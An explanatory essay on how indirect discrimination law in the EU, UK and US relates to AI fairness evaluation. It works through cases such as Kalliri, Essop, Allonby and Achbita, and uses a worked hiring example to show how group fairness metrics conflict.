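# Contextual legal tests for discrimination in AI evaluation

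## What indirect discrimination law asks and what an AI evaluation reports

Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Members of the group share a protected characteristic, which is a trait, such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. An organisation can discriminate indirectly without intending to and without asking anyone's sex or ethnicity. Many complaints about software that sorts job applicants or loan requests therefore concern indirect discrimination, because the software applies the same procedure to everyone and can still produce unequal results. People who test such software for bias mostly use statistics. Judges use statistics too, but they also ask whether the organisation had a good enough reason for the practice, which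 bias tests usually don't assess.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law defines direct and indirect discrimination in a few directives, which member states must write into national law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) covers sex discrimination at work. It defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably on grounds of sex than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with the other, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the practice and the means of reaching that aim are "appropriate and necessary". The directives on race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation use the same formula.

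Section 19 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010* splits the formula into four conditions. A discriminates against B by applying a practice to B if:

- A also applies it, or would apply it, to people who lack B's characteristic;
- it puts, or would put, people with B's characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with everyone else;
- B suffers that disadvantage, or would suffer it;
- A cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

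Since January 2024, a new section 19A has also allowed claims by people who lack the protected characteristic but suffer substantively the same disadvantage. For example, a short man might use it to challenge a height rule that mainly excludes women.

In *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), the UK Supreme Court distinguished direct discrimination, where a protected characteristic causes the treatment, from indirect discrimination, where a practice causes the disadvantage, even if nobody had the characteristic in mind. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the classification matters because a defendant can justify indirect discrimination on fairly broad grounds, whereas direct discrimination admits only a few exceptions.

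Using a proxy does not always move a case into the more lenient category of indirect discrimination. UK courts find direct discrimination where a criterion corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic, as retirement age did to sex in one English case. EU law likewise treats discrimination based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, because it regards pregnancy as inseparable from sex. On that reasoning, a model that never receives an applicant's sex but relies on a perfect substitute for it risks a finding of direct discrimination, whereas relying on a loose correlate, such as height, raises the issue of indirect discrimination.

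### A height rule and the order of a case

In 2007 the Greek police advertised places at their training schools. Candidates of either sex had to be at least 1.70 m tall without shoes. Maria-Eleni Kalliri measured 1.68 m, so her local police station returned her application. Her challenge lasted about fourteen years and went through every stage of the legal test.

A claimant first identifies the contested practice, which is the provision, criterion or practice she blames for the disadvantage. Kalliri challenged one line in a presidential decree. In an AI system, the contested practice could be an input feature, a cut-off score, a whole model or the use of a model at all. The claimant then names the protected group and its comparator, the group the court will compare it with. In Kalliri's case, these were women and men seeking entry to the schools. UK law also requires that the two groups'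 circumstances not differ materially.

Next the claimant has to show the disadvantage. According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020), EU law requires her by this stage to have shown a harm that has happened or probably will, that falls significantly on a protected group, and that is disproportionate compared with others in a similar situation. UK courts commonly accept statistics as proof, and EU law allows but does not require them. The claimant does not have to explain the disparity, which helps anyone challenging an opaque model. In *Essop*, minority ethnic and older candidates failed a civil service promotion test more often, for reasons nobody had found, and the UK Supreme Court held that they did not need to prove the reason.

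If the facts support a presumption of discrimination, the claimant has a prima facie case, and Article 19 of the directive then requires the respondent to prove that no breach occurred. The British equivalent, section 136 of the 2010 Act, requires the court to find a contravention if the facts would support one in the absence of any other explanation, unless the respondent shows otherwise. According to the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, the burden of proof still starts with the claimant, so an allegation alone does not shift it.

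The respondent's main defence is objective justification, which means that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Most of the argument over this defence concerns proportionality, which is whether the means suit the aim, are necessary for it and do not burden the affected group too much.

Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, referred Kalliri's case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Kalliri* (2017), the EU court found no direct discrimination, since the decree treated men and women identically. It accepted that the decree disadvantaged women, because the Greek court had already found that far more women than men are shorter than 1.70 m. It also accepted the proper functioning of the police as a legitimate aim, but had doubts about using a minimum height to achieve it. Traffic control and helping the public do not clearly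 require much physical force. Where a duty does require it, a shorter person may well have the aptitude, and a physical test would identify able candidates with less harm to women. The court also thought it relevant that Greece had admitted women to the police at 1.65 m until 2003, and that its armed forces, port police and coast guard took women from 1.60 m.

The Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-409/16* (2017), explains that the Court of Justice interprets EU law and the national court decides the dispute. The Council of State did so in plenary session in June 2021 and rejected the ministers' appeal. According to the figures before it, reported by Mitsopoulou (2021) in *Kalliri follow-up*, about 81% of women and 20% of men were shorter than 1.70 m, so the rule excluded women at about four times the rate of men.

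The earlier history of the case suggests that the ratio did not decide it. In 2008 a seven-member bench of the Greek Council of State found the same rule justified. Kalliri won in a lower court the same year, and the ministers appealed to the Council. In the Council's *18/2014* (2014), the five members of a smaller bench split three ways. Two thought that the demands of police work justified the rule. One would have accepted a common minimum in principle, but not one so high that it excluded, on Kalliri's evidence, more than 80% of women. The other two found no justification, because police duties vary and athletic tests could show who was fit for them.

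All five accepted that the rule disadvantaged women more than men, but they disagreed about what the police needed and how much exclusion that need could justify. The disagreement extended to Germany, where a higher administrative court upheld a 1.63 m minimum for police applicants in 2018, according to a German lawyer's comment in Mitsopoulou's report. The court relied heavily on a scientific study linking that height to fitness for most police duties, and it saw no conflict with *Kalliri*.

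### The American version

The United States recognised indirect discrimination before either Britain or the EU put it into law. In the US Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), Black employees at a power plant challenged a requirement of a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither of which was meant to measure ability to learn a particular job. The Court read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal statute on employment discrimination, as covering practices "fair in form but discriminatory in operation", with business necessity as the test. Congress codified the burdens of proof in 1991, as *The Roots of Disparate Impact* recounts. The official summary of the Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) sets out three steps. The plaintiff shows a disproportionate effect. The employer answers that the practice is job related and consistent with business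 necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs. So the American plaintiff has to produce the less discriminatory alternative, whereas in EU and UK law the defendant must prove that the chosen means were necessary, although under *Essop* claimants are expected to challenge an assertion that nothing else was possible. Disparate treatment, the US counterpart of direct discrimination, requires discriminatory intent, unlike direct discrimination in European law.

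### Rules, standards and scores

Lawyers call the Greek height minimum a rule and the ban on indirect discrimination, which defeated it, a standard. A rule fixes in advance what counts, so any police station with a measuring tape could apply the minimum to Kalliri and get the same answer. The ban uses words such as "particular disadvantage", "legitimate" and "necessary" to identify what matters, and a judge decides on the facts what satisfies them. Rules are predictable and cheap to apply, but they can give the wrong result: a 1.70 m minimum turns away a fit woman of 1.68 m however well she would do the job. A standard can take account of her fitness, but applying it takes more time and money and the outcome is less certain, as Kalliri found over fourteen years.

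An AI evaluation works much more like a rule. Evaluators run the system on test inputs they choose or examine past decisions they select, score the results by a fixed procedure, and report the scores. When the subject is discrimination, the scores are usually group fairness metrics, which compare a system's outcomes or errors across groups.

Suppose the Greek police had screened applicants with a model that behaved exactly like the height rule. On the population figures above, an evaluator would have reported a pass rate of 19% for women and 80% for men, a gap of 61 percentage points and a ratio of 0.24. The report might also have marked the model as passing or failing against a chosen threshold. These results would have been correct and useful to Kalliri's lawyers. But the Greek judges on both sides could have accepted them, because the report would not have addressed the questions that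 divided the judges, which were whether police work requires tall officers and whether a fitness test would do instead.

According to Weerts and colleagues, a practitioner who asks what value of a fairness metric would make a system lawful will usually get some version of "it depends".

### Contextual equality

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU discrimination law is flexible by design. Legislators wrote the directives in general terms so that member states could adapt them. Courts have avoided strict thresholds because how much disparity the law allows depends on the type of harm, whether it affects a minority, and the country's history of injustice. Judges decide case by case who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare it with, which evidence to admit and what can justify a disparity, and each decision affects the others. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual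 equality", consider its flexibility valuable, and conclude that nobody can or should automate it. A developer who hard-codes one metric and one threshold makes a choice that belongs to the courts.

The paper is critical of current practice, however. Because the law is flexible, someone who wants to discriminate can pick whichever metric makes the system look fairest. The law has also relied on people noticing that something is wrong. Kalliri knew the rule and knew she was two centimetres too short to meet it, but a jobseeker who never sees an advertisement, or a shopper who never sees the better price, has nothing to compare. Courts and equality bodies have handled complicated arrangements by judging each part separately, as they did with public housing policies in Hungary, but it may not be possible to separate a complex trained model into parts in that way.

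For these reasons, Wachter and colleagues want to standardise the evidence while leaving its interpretation to judges. They propose a baseline statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of rejections with its share of acceptances within strata of similar people. Claimants, companies and regulators would all start from the same numbers.

The case against automation rests on two claims. The first is that the law contains no formula to encode, which *Kalliri* supports. This counts against a metric with a cut-off, the kind of tool the paper mostly considered in 2020. It does not by itself rule out a language model that reads the facts of a case and argues towards a conclusion, because such a model needs no cut-off. The second claim is that these are normative or political choices, which the law gives to judges. Better technology does not affect this claim. Even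 if a model had perfectly predicted the plenary vote of 2021, Greek law would still have given the decision to the Council of State.

### Three meanings of "operationalize"

People who propose to "operationalize" discrimination law for AI can mean at least three different things.

1. They may want to automate the verdict. Software takes in the facts about a practice and returns "lawful" or "unlawful". This is the project that Wachter and colleagues reject.
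2. They may want to standardise the evidence. Everyone who examines a practice measures the same things in the same way: the same population, the same groups, the same pass rates. The Greek height figures are evidence of this sort, and two judges can agree on every one of them and still vote differently.
3. They may want to structure the human judgment. People decide, but they work through a fixed series of questions and record their reasons. Section 19 and the shifting burden of proof already do some of this.

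A second appeal, which the UK Supreme Court decided together with *Essop*, shows how far the third meaning extends. A Muslim prison chaplain complained about a pay scale that rewarded length of service, because the prison service had employed Muslim chaplains on salaries only since 2002. The court held that a tribunal must consider alternative means if someone suggests them or they are obvious. But it left the tribunal's finding of justification in place, because whether an alternative existed was a question of fact for the tribunal.

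Each meaning also needs its own test of success. Standard evidence works if two teams with the same data produce the same table. Structured judgment works if decision-makers stop skipping questions and others can check their reasons. An automated verdict has to be right, and in January 2014 being right would have required choosing among three positions on the height rule, each supported by at least one member of Greece's highest administrative court.

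## Group fairness metrics and what each one assumes

Researchers have proposed dozens of group fairness metrics, which differ in the quantity they compare across groups. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Fairness and machine learning*, sort them into three families: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and predictions that mean the same thing for every group.

An invented hiring example shows how fairness metrics can give different results for the same model. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 300, so their base rates are 50% and 30%. In both groups, a screening model selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones.

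| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 20% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified (precision) | 80% | 63% |

A qualified person has the same chance of being shortlisted in either group. But people in group B are shortlisted less often overall, and an employer who hires from B's shortlist will end up with more unqualified staff than one who hires from group A's.

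### Five definitions

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the model selects the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant is qualified, and G is the applicant's group. Y is also called the label. The vertical bar means "among people for whom".

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The example fails demographic parity, with selection rates of 50% against 38%. The ratio is 0.76, just under the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The formula does not include Y, so anyone who adopts this metric assumes that recorded qualifications should not settle who deserves the job. Weerts and colleagues give two possible reasons for that view. The record may be wrong, for example because past managers underrated people in group B, or it may be accurate but reflect an old injustice that the employer should not pass on. Demographic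 parity also ignores who gets selected within each group, so an employer who chose carefully from A and at random from B could still pass.

Conditional statistical parity requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some respect X:

P(D = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D = 1 | X = x, G = B), for every value x

In university admissions, X might be the course, since some courses are harder to get into than others. Conditional demographic disparity, the baseline statistic that Wachter and colleagues proposed, also compares people within strata. Conditioning on X assumes that X is a legitimate reason to treat people differently. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) compares the choice of X to objective justification in law, and warns that an X closely tied to the protected characteristic can hide the disparity.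 The Greek height rule is an extreme case. If an evaluator groups candidates by height, men and women pass at the same rate in every stratum, because nobody below 1.70 m passes and everybody above it does.

Equalized odds requires equal selection rates among the qualified, and separately among the unqualified:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds assumes that the label is both accurate and a fair basis for the decision, which, as Weerts and colleagues point out, amounts to accepting the status quo. This is a strong assumption in hiring, where labels often come from earlier hiring decisions. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes how Sariola and colleagues tested it using data from a large audit study of age discrimination. When they equalised the age groups' base rates in the data, the resulting classifiers looked unbiased on conventional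 metrics, but a disparity of 10 percentage points remained once they corrected the bias in the test labels.

Predictive parity requires equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The example fails this metric, with 80% for one group and 63% for the other. Grazioso and colleagues observe that the metric reflects the decision-maker's perspective, since an employer wants a "yes" from the model to be equally reliable for every group. The formula leaves out qualified applicants whom the model rejected, and it again assumes that the label is correct.

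Calibration within groups applies to models that output a score S between 0 and 1. It requires the score to match the actual share of qualified people in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and each group g

Suppose the screener gives 0.8 to everyone it selects and 0.2 to everyone it rejects. Both scores are accurate for group A, where 400 of the 500 selected and 100 of the 500 rejected are qualified. In group B the true shares are 63% and 10%, so the scores overrate its applicants at both levels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that when a score means different things in different groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Calibration concerns what to believe about people. It gives little guidance on who should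 get the job, and a calibrated score is compatible with very unequal selection rates.

All five metrics also take the pool of people as given. Suppose 300 more unqualified people from group B apply and the model rejects all of them. Decisions about earlier applicants stay the same, but B's selection rate drops from 38% to 29%, and the share of its unqualified applicants who are selected drops from 20% to 14%, so the model now fails equalized odds. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes the same point about courts. If more people who will not reoffend enter the pool of Black defendants, that group's false positive rate falls, even though the court detains the same number of people who would not have reoffended.

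With a chatbot, the evaluator creates the pool by writing the prompts. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, illustrates this with a rule that flags a model if stereotype keywords appear in more than 5% of responses in the worst-scoring slice of the test. The rate was 23% when the prompts asked for a story and 4% when they asked for a human resources memo, so whether the rule flagged the same behaviour depended on the kind of writing the evaluator had asked for.

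### Why the criteria conflict

Better engineering would not rescue the screener, short of making it perfect, because the two groups have different base rates. Write p for a group's base rate, t for the share of its qualified applicants whom the model selects, and f for the share of its unqualified applicants whom it selects. Then:

selection rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Equalized odds requires t and f to be the same in both groups. The gap in selection rates is then the difference in base rates multiplied by (t − f), which here is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the 12 percentage points in the table. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or t equals f. If t equals f, the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it does no better than random selection.

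Precision runs into the same problem. For every qualified person selected, the model selects (1 − p) × f / (p × t) unqualified ones. That is 0.25 in group A and 0.58 in group B. With t and f fixed, the figure depends only on the base rate, so precision has to differ unless the model never selects an unqualified person. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the relationship as:

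FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate (f above), FNR is the false negative rate (1 − t), and PPV is precision. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot also have the same values for both error rates.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both were right about the numbers. In the Florida county's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. (Those base rates are themselves open to question, since such data record arrests and not crimes.)

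Trying to repair the hiring model shows what each fix costs:

- To raise B's precision to 80% while still selecting its 240 qualified people, the model may select only 60 unqualified ones. B's selection rate falls to 30%, and the ratio between the groups worsens from 0.76 to 0.60.
- To raise B's selection rate to 50%, the model must select 500 people from a group with 300 qualified members. Precision cannot then exceed 60%.
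- Selecting 300 people from each group, 240 of them qualified, equalises both selection rates and precision. But a qualified person now has a 48% chance in group A and an 80% chance in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They required calibration within groups, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. If p is the qualified share of a group, y is the average score of qualified people, and x is the average score of unqualified people, then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. For group A, where p = 1/2, this gives x = 1 − y. For group B, where p = 3/10, it gives x = 3/7 × (1 − y). Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. They also proved that coming close to all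 three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human decision-makers as well as software.

A rule can make perfect predictions and still exclude most members of a group. If the Greek police had defined a qualified candidate as one at least 1.70 m tall, their height requirement would have made no errors. It would have satisfied equalized odds and predictive parity while turning away most women.

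The conflict also limits what failing a metric can prove. If failing any one of these metrics were enough to make a system unlawful, every useful but imperfect screener would be unlawful wherever base rates differed. A court or regulator would need a reason from outside the algebra to give one failure more weight than another.

### Coverage, practice and reason

Three things a discrimination lawyer would want to know appear in none of the formulas.

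One question is whether the law applies. The EU directives cover more characteristics in employment than in access to goods and services. Weerts and colleagues note that for goods and services, the directives protect only racial or ethnic origin and sex. If A and B were younger and older people, the figures in the table could support a claim under those directives about jobs but not about loans. If A and B were richer and poorer people, income alone would not bring the case within the directives. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that the groups an algorithm harms may not match the law's closed list of protected characteristics.

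The formulas also don't identify which practice to contest. A selection rate reflects the combined effects of the advertisement, the data, the model, the cut-off and the recruiter. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that searches for and shortlists candidates on another company's platform. The agency lacked key information about how the platform matched people to jobs. The audit found that unequal outcomes can come from interactions between software, staff discretion, poor data and the order of the stages, so there may be no single component responsible. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that if each vendor tunes its component to a different metric, the combined system may meet none of them.

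Equalized odds also doesn't account for the reason for the gap. Suppose "qualified" in the table means holding a driving licence. An employer has an obvious reason to require one for delivering parcels, but probably not for answering telephones, where a claimant would challenge the requirement. The numbers in the table are the same for both jobs, so the screener satisfies equalized odds in both cases.

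### Metrics as warning signals

People who build these tools can reply that competent practitioners use metrics to flag possible discrimination for investigation, not as legal verdicts. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska et al., 2026) takes roughly this position. Its team, which included lawyers and staff of InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment platform, built a dashboard for monitoring hiring systems already in use. They accept that a metric alone cannot assess a legitimate aim or proportionality, and that a court may find discrimination in a system that a metric rates as fair, but they still consider metrics valuable for identifying risk.

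This reply is good as far as it goes, because the law also uses statistics as evidence that can raise a presumption and oblige the other side to explain. But an alarm needs settings, and these bring back many of the choices that the reply was meant to avoid. The InfoJobs staff wanted recommended alert thresholds, a baseline group, a definition of a qualified candidate, and a minimum number of candidates per group. The minimum number is mostly a statistical question, while the other settings depend on what the employer owes to whom. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 12-point gap in the example has a margin of error of about 4 points. With 50 in each group, the margin is about 19 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) reviews work that treats gaps as uncertain estimates for this reason.

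Tests can also suggest discrimination where there is none. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) examines two common tests for a double standard, meaning a higher bar for one group than for another. One compares selection rates, and misleads when the analyst lacks relevant facts about the people. The other compares success rates among those selected, assuming that a group held to a higher bar will do better afterwards. That test can mislead too. In the paper's example, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but borrowers repay at 71% in one group and 64% in the other because the first group contains more very safe borrowers.

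Gaebler and Goel proved that when both tests give the same result, that result is correct, provided that a person's likelihood of belonging to one group steadily rises or steadily falls as the estimated chance of success increases. This condition tends to hold when people in each group are about equally hard to judge. They found that it held approximately in data on lending, law students, criminal defendants and police stops. In data on 2.8 million police stops in California, the combined test indicated widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

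The two tests give conflicting results in the applicant table. Group B's lower selection rate suggests that B faced a higher standard, while its lower precision suggests a lower one, so the combined test finds nothing. That result is reasonable for a test of double standards. But indirect discrimination usually involves a single standard for everyone, as the Greek height rule did, and even a perfect test for double standards would not have flagged that rule.

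Missed alarms are a more serious weakness than false alarms, which take up some of an organisation's time, because nobody investigates after a missed one. At Barcelona Activa, overall outcomes for women and men were statistically indistinguishable, but the auditors found substantial disparities beneath the overall figures. Sariola and colleagues' classifiers looked fair until the labels were corrected. Defending metrics as warning signals therefore works when a metric shows a gap, but fails if a company offers the absence of a gap as proof that its system is lawful.

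In practice, a group metric can also be mistaken for a legal verdict when it is only a signal. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, rightly notes that group metrics cannot identify which individual decisions were unfair, but then describes a selection ratio that stays too low as falling short of "legal parity". Reporting several metrics makes this mistake harder to make. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports both selection gaps and error gaps for every domain it studies, because a single number can hide the trade-off between them.

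### More groups, more outcomes, and who chooses

Decisions often have more than two possible outcomes, as when a bank offers three kinds of loan. Evaluators commonly simplify by testing one outcome against all the others combined. People also belong to more than one group, so a screener may treat women fairly on average, and Black people fairly on average, while treating Black women badly.

Grazioso and colleagues measured the disparity that this simplification hides. They sorted people in a well-known set of US census records into three classes by income and education, trained a model to predict the class, and compared its predictions for men and women. Testing "low income, low education" against everything else gave a demographic parity gap of 0.05. Looking at all three classes separately gave 0.32, because most of the disparity was in a different class. On a second dataset, about university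 students, the simplification understated one gap by 0.40. It occasionally overstated a gap, by up to 0.16.

Their alternative reports the largest gap between any two groups for any outcome. Combining characteristics such as gender and nationality produces small groups, and the largest of many noisy gaps tends to overstate the true gap. They also found an exception to the incompatibility results. With three or more classes, demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold despite different base rates, for instance if the groups differ only in how they divide between two classes that the model treats identically. They expect this to be extremely rare.

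An evaluator may also find a severe gap for a combined group, such as older gay men, that fits no settled legal category. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a claimant who could not prove discrimination on grounds of age or sexual orientation alone could not establish it by combining the two. Weerts and colleagues found in 2023 that the court had still not explicitly recognised intersectional discrimination.

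According to Grazioso and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but does not specify how to measure it. That leaves the choice of metric to providers, standards bodies and ultimately whoever interprets discrimination law. A provider could formally meet the duty with the one-against-the-rest shortcut. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) similarly finds that, for the Act's accuracy requirement, neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe which performance metric to use in a given context or what form a justification for that choice should take.

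Grazioso and colleagues recommend that providers document their choice of metric, since each metric reflects a different conception of equality. The Act already requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what their data measure. For the hiring model, the provider would have to document why the employer trusts its record of who is qualified, and why the job requires that qualification.

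## Choosing whom to compare

The previous section treated the two groups and the pool of applicants as given for every metric. In a discrimination case, the parties argue about both the groups and the pool, because a different pool can make a large disparity disappear. As Wachter and colleagues point out, the EU directives do not specify who belongs in the comparator group, so courts usually start from the contested practice.

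### How the practice fixes the pool

In 1996 Accrington and Rossendale College, in the north of England, employed 341 part-time lecturers by the hour. New laws had given part-timers benefits similar to those of full-time staff. To save an estimated £13,000 a year, the college ended the lecturers' contracts and offered to take them back through an agency as self-employed workers. Debra Allonby, who taught office technology, lost income, sick pay and a career structure. She claimed indirect sex discrimination.

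The Court of Appeal's *Allonby v Accrington & Rossendale College & Ors* (2001) had to decide which practice she was contesting. Allonby argued that the college had made salaried employment a condition of avoiding dismissal. The college replied that it had merely required lecturers to register with the agency if they wanted to come back. The figures look very different depending on whom one counts:

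| Pool | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All lecturers at the college | 67 of 177 were salaried (38%) | 61 of 292 were salaried (21%) |
| Hourly-paid lecturers only | 0 of 110 | 0 of 231 |
| People on the agency's database | 18,050 registered | 19,909 registered |

The court accepted Allonby's description of the requirement. A claimant may choose which requirement to challenge, provided that the description realistically reflects what happened, and registering with the agency affected re-engagement, not dismissal. The pool was therefore everyone who would have kept a job but for the condition, which meant the whole teaching staff. Lord Justice Sedley was wary of an earlier view that choosing a pool is a matter of fact or discretion. He called it a matter of "logic", because a defined practice will usually have only one pool in which its effect can be tested.

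This helps automate the choice of pool, but only up to a point, because the logic has to start from a contested practice and each side had offered a plausible one. An evaluator who counted only the hourly-paid lecturers would have found no disparity, since the college dismissed all of them.

### A single source of the inequality

Allonby also wanted the same rate of pay as a male lecturer still employed by the college. In *Allonby* (2004), the European Court of Justice rejected that comparison because the college set his pay, while she agreed hers with the agency. The difference therefore had no "single source", meaning no body that was responsible for the inequality and could restore equal treatment. The college's fee to the agency influenced her pay, but the court did not think that was enough.

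Her pension claim fared better. A state pension scheme for teachers admitted only people with a contract of employment. Because the state had written that rule for teachers generally, the European Court of Justice held that she could rely on statistics about all teachers who counted as workers and met the scheme's other conditions. She did not need to identify a better-paid man at her own employer. The legislature was the single source of the rule, and the rule's scope determined who belonged in the comparison.

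Wachter and colleagues call a rule's scope its "reach" and show how it determines which statistics a court will admit. The EU court rejected figures showing that women did most of the part-time work in Berlin, because the contested rule covered all of Germany. For a rule that covered only Bavarian civil servants, the relevant figures were Bavarian.

An online platform's reach is harder to determine. If Amazon advertises a job, the pool could be everyone in the world who might see the advertisement, everyone who applied, or every applicant with the minimum qualifications. Whether the comparison shows a disparity can depend on the choice between the last two. The screener in the earlier applicant table selected 50% of all applicants from one group and 38% from the other, but 80% of the qualified applicants from each.

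Shared software raises the single-source problem again. Suppose a hundred employers license the same screening model and each picks its own cut-off. A woman rejected by one employer can compare herself with the men who applied there, but she would struggle to compare herself with men accepted by a more lenient employer, because no single party set both cut-offs. If the vendor imposes one cut-off on every customer, the case for pooling the applicants is stronger, although she would still need a legal claim against someone. Courts developed the single-source idea for equal pay and may not apply it unchanged to hiring. Even so, an auditor can usefully ask who could have removed the difference before merging data from several organisations.

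### Hypothetical people and narrow groups

Sometimes no suitable comparator exists. The directives' definition of direct discrimination covers how another person "would be treated", so a claimant can ask a court to imagine a comparator. Equal pay law has been stricter. Wachter and colleagues report that courts often accept hypothetical comparators in pay cases, but the 2004 *Allonby* judgment restates the rule that a worker in a company pension scheme cannot claim what the other sex would have received if nobody of that sex does, or has done, comparable work there. The EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive relaxed this by allowing other evidence, including statistics and a hypothetical comparison, where no real comparator is available. It also wrote the single-source test into legislation.

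The disadvantaged group can be as broad as "women" or much narrower. *Roca Álvarez* (2010) concerned a Spanish law that gave employed mothers time off to feed a baby, but gave it to employed fathers only if the mother was also an employee. Most men lost nothing, but the Court of Justice still found sex discrimination against fathers whose partners were not employees.

Looking at a narrow group can reveal a harm that an average over all men would hide, but it can also help a defendant. Courts have sometimes asked whether the protected group makes up most of the people who lose out. Suppose women are 60 of 100 rejected applicants and 40 of 100 accepted ones. A company could split the women into three ethnic groups, each with 20 rejected applicants, and correctly say that none of these groups is a majority of the rejected. Wachter and colleagues call this tactic "divide and conquer". It fails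 if the court compares each group's share of rejections with its share of acceptances. Together, the three groups make up 60% of rejections and 40% of acceptances, so at least one must have a larger share of rejections than of acceptances.

### Headscarves and the legal category

The choice of comparator can decide which kind of discrimination a court considers. In *Achbita* (2017), the security company G4S dismissed a receptionist in Belgium after she said she would start wearing an Islamic headscarf at work. The company banned all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief.

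One possible comparator is a colleague who doesn't want to display any belief. That colleague keeps the job without giving anything up, so the receptionist seems to have lost hers because of her religion, which would be direct discrimination. Another comparator is a colleague who wants to wear a cross or a political badge. The rule treats the receptionist and this colleague alike, so she can claim at most indirect discrimination.

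The Court of Justice made the second comparison. It found no direct discrimination but left open the possibility of indirect discrimination if the rule put followers of a particular religion at a particular disadvantage. An employer could then try to justify the rule by its wish to appear neutral to customers. Eleanor Sharpston, the Advocate General who advised the Court before it ruled in a companion case about an engineer in France, had made the first comparison. She reasoned that an engineer who did not display a religion would have kept the job, so the dismissal was direct discrimination.

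*WABE* (2021) joined two German cases. In the first, a nursery operator banned all visible signs of belief in front of children and parents, and had also made an employee remove a cross. The Court followed *Achbita*. In the second, a chain of chemists had banned only "conspicuous, large-sized" signs. A woman who wears a small cross on a necklace can comply with that rule without changing anything, while a woman who wears a headscarf cannot. The Court held that such a rule can be direct discrimination if its criterion is inextricably linked to particular religions, and that believers can be compared with each other.

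An evaluator who compares religious applicants with non-religious ones may therefore be making the wrong comparison. One video-interview tool might lower scores for any visible religious symbol, and another only for headscarves. If the samples contain enough headscarves, both tools could produce the same gap between religious and non-religious applicants. Under the reasoning in *WABE*, the second tool looks much more like direct discrimination, which is far harder to defend.

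### Proxies and combined grounds

Auditors often search for features that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, but a correlation between the two may not satisfy a court. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina and his Danish-born partner financed a car. The lender asked him, but not her, for extra proof of identity because his driving licence gave a birthplace outside the EU. He argued that the practice favoured people of Danish ethnicity.

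The Court of Justice found no discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, direct or indirect. As Wachter and colleagues recount, it refused to presume that "each sovereign State has one, and only one, ethnic origin", and it asked for a "specific concrete comparison" rather than a general, abstract one. It reasoned similarly in *Maniero* (2018), about a scholarship open only to people who had passed a German state law examination. Nothing before the Court showed that the examination requirement affected one ethnic group more than others. A Swedish labour court, by contrast, accepted that a language requirement for a job could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, but found the requirement justified.

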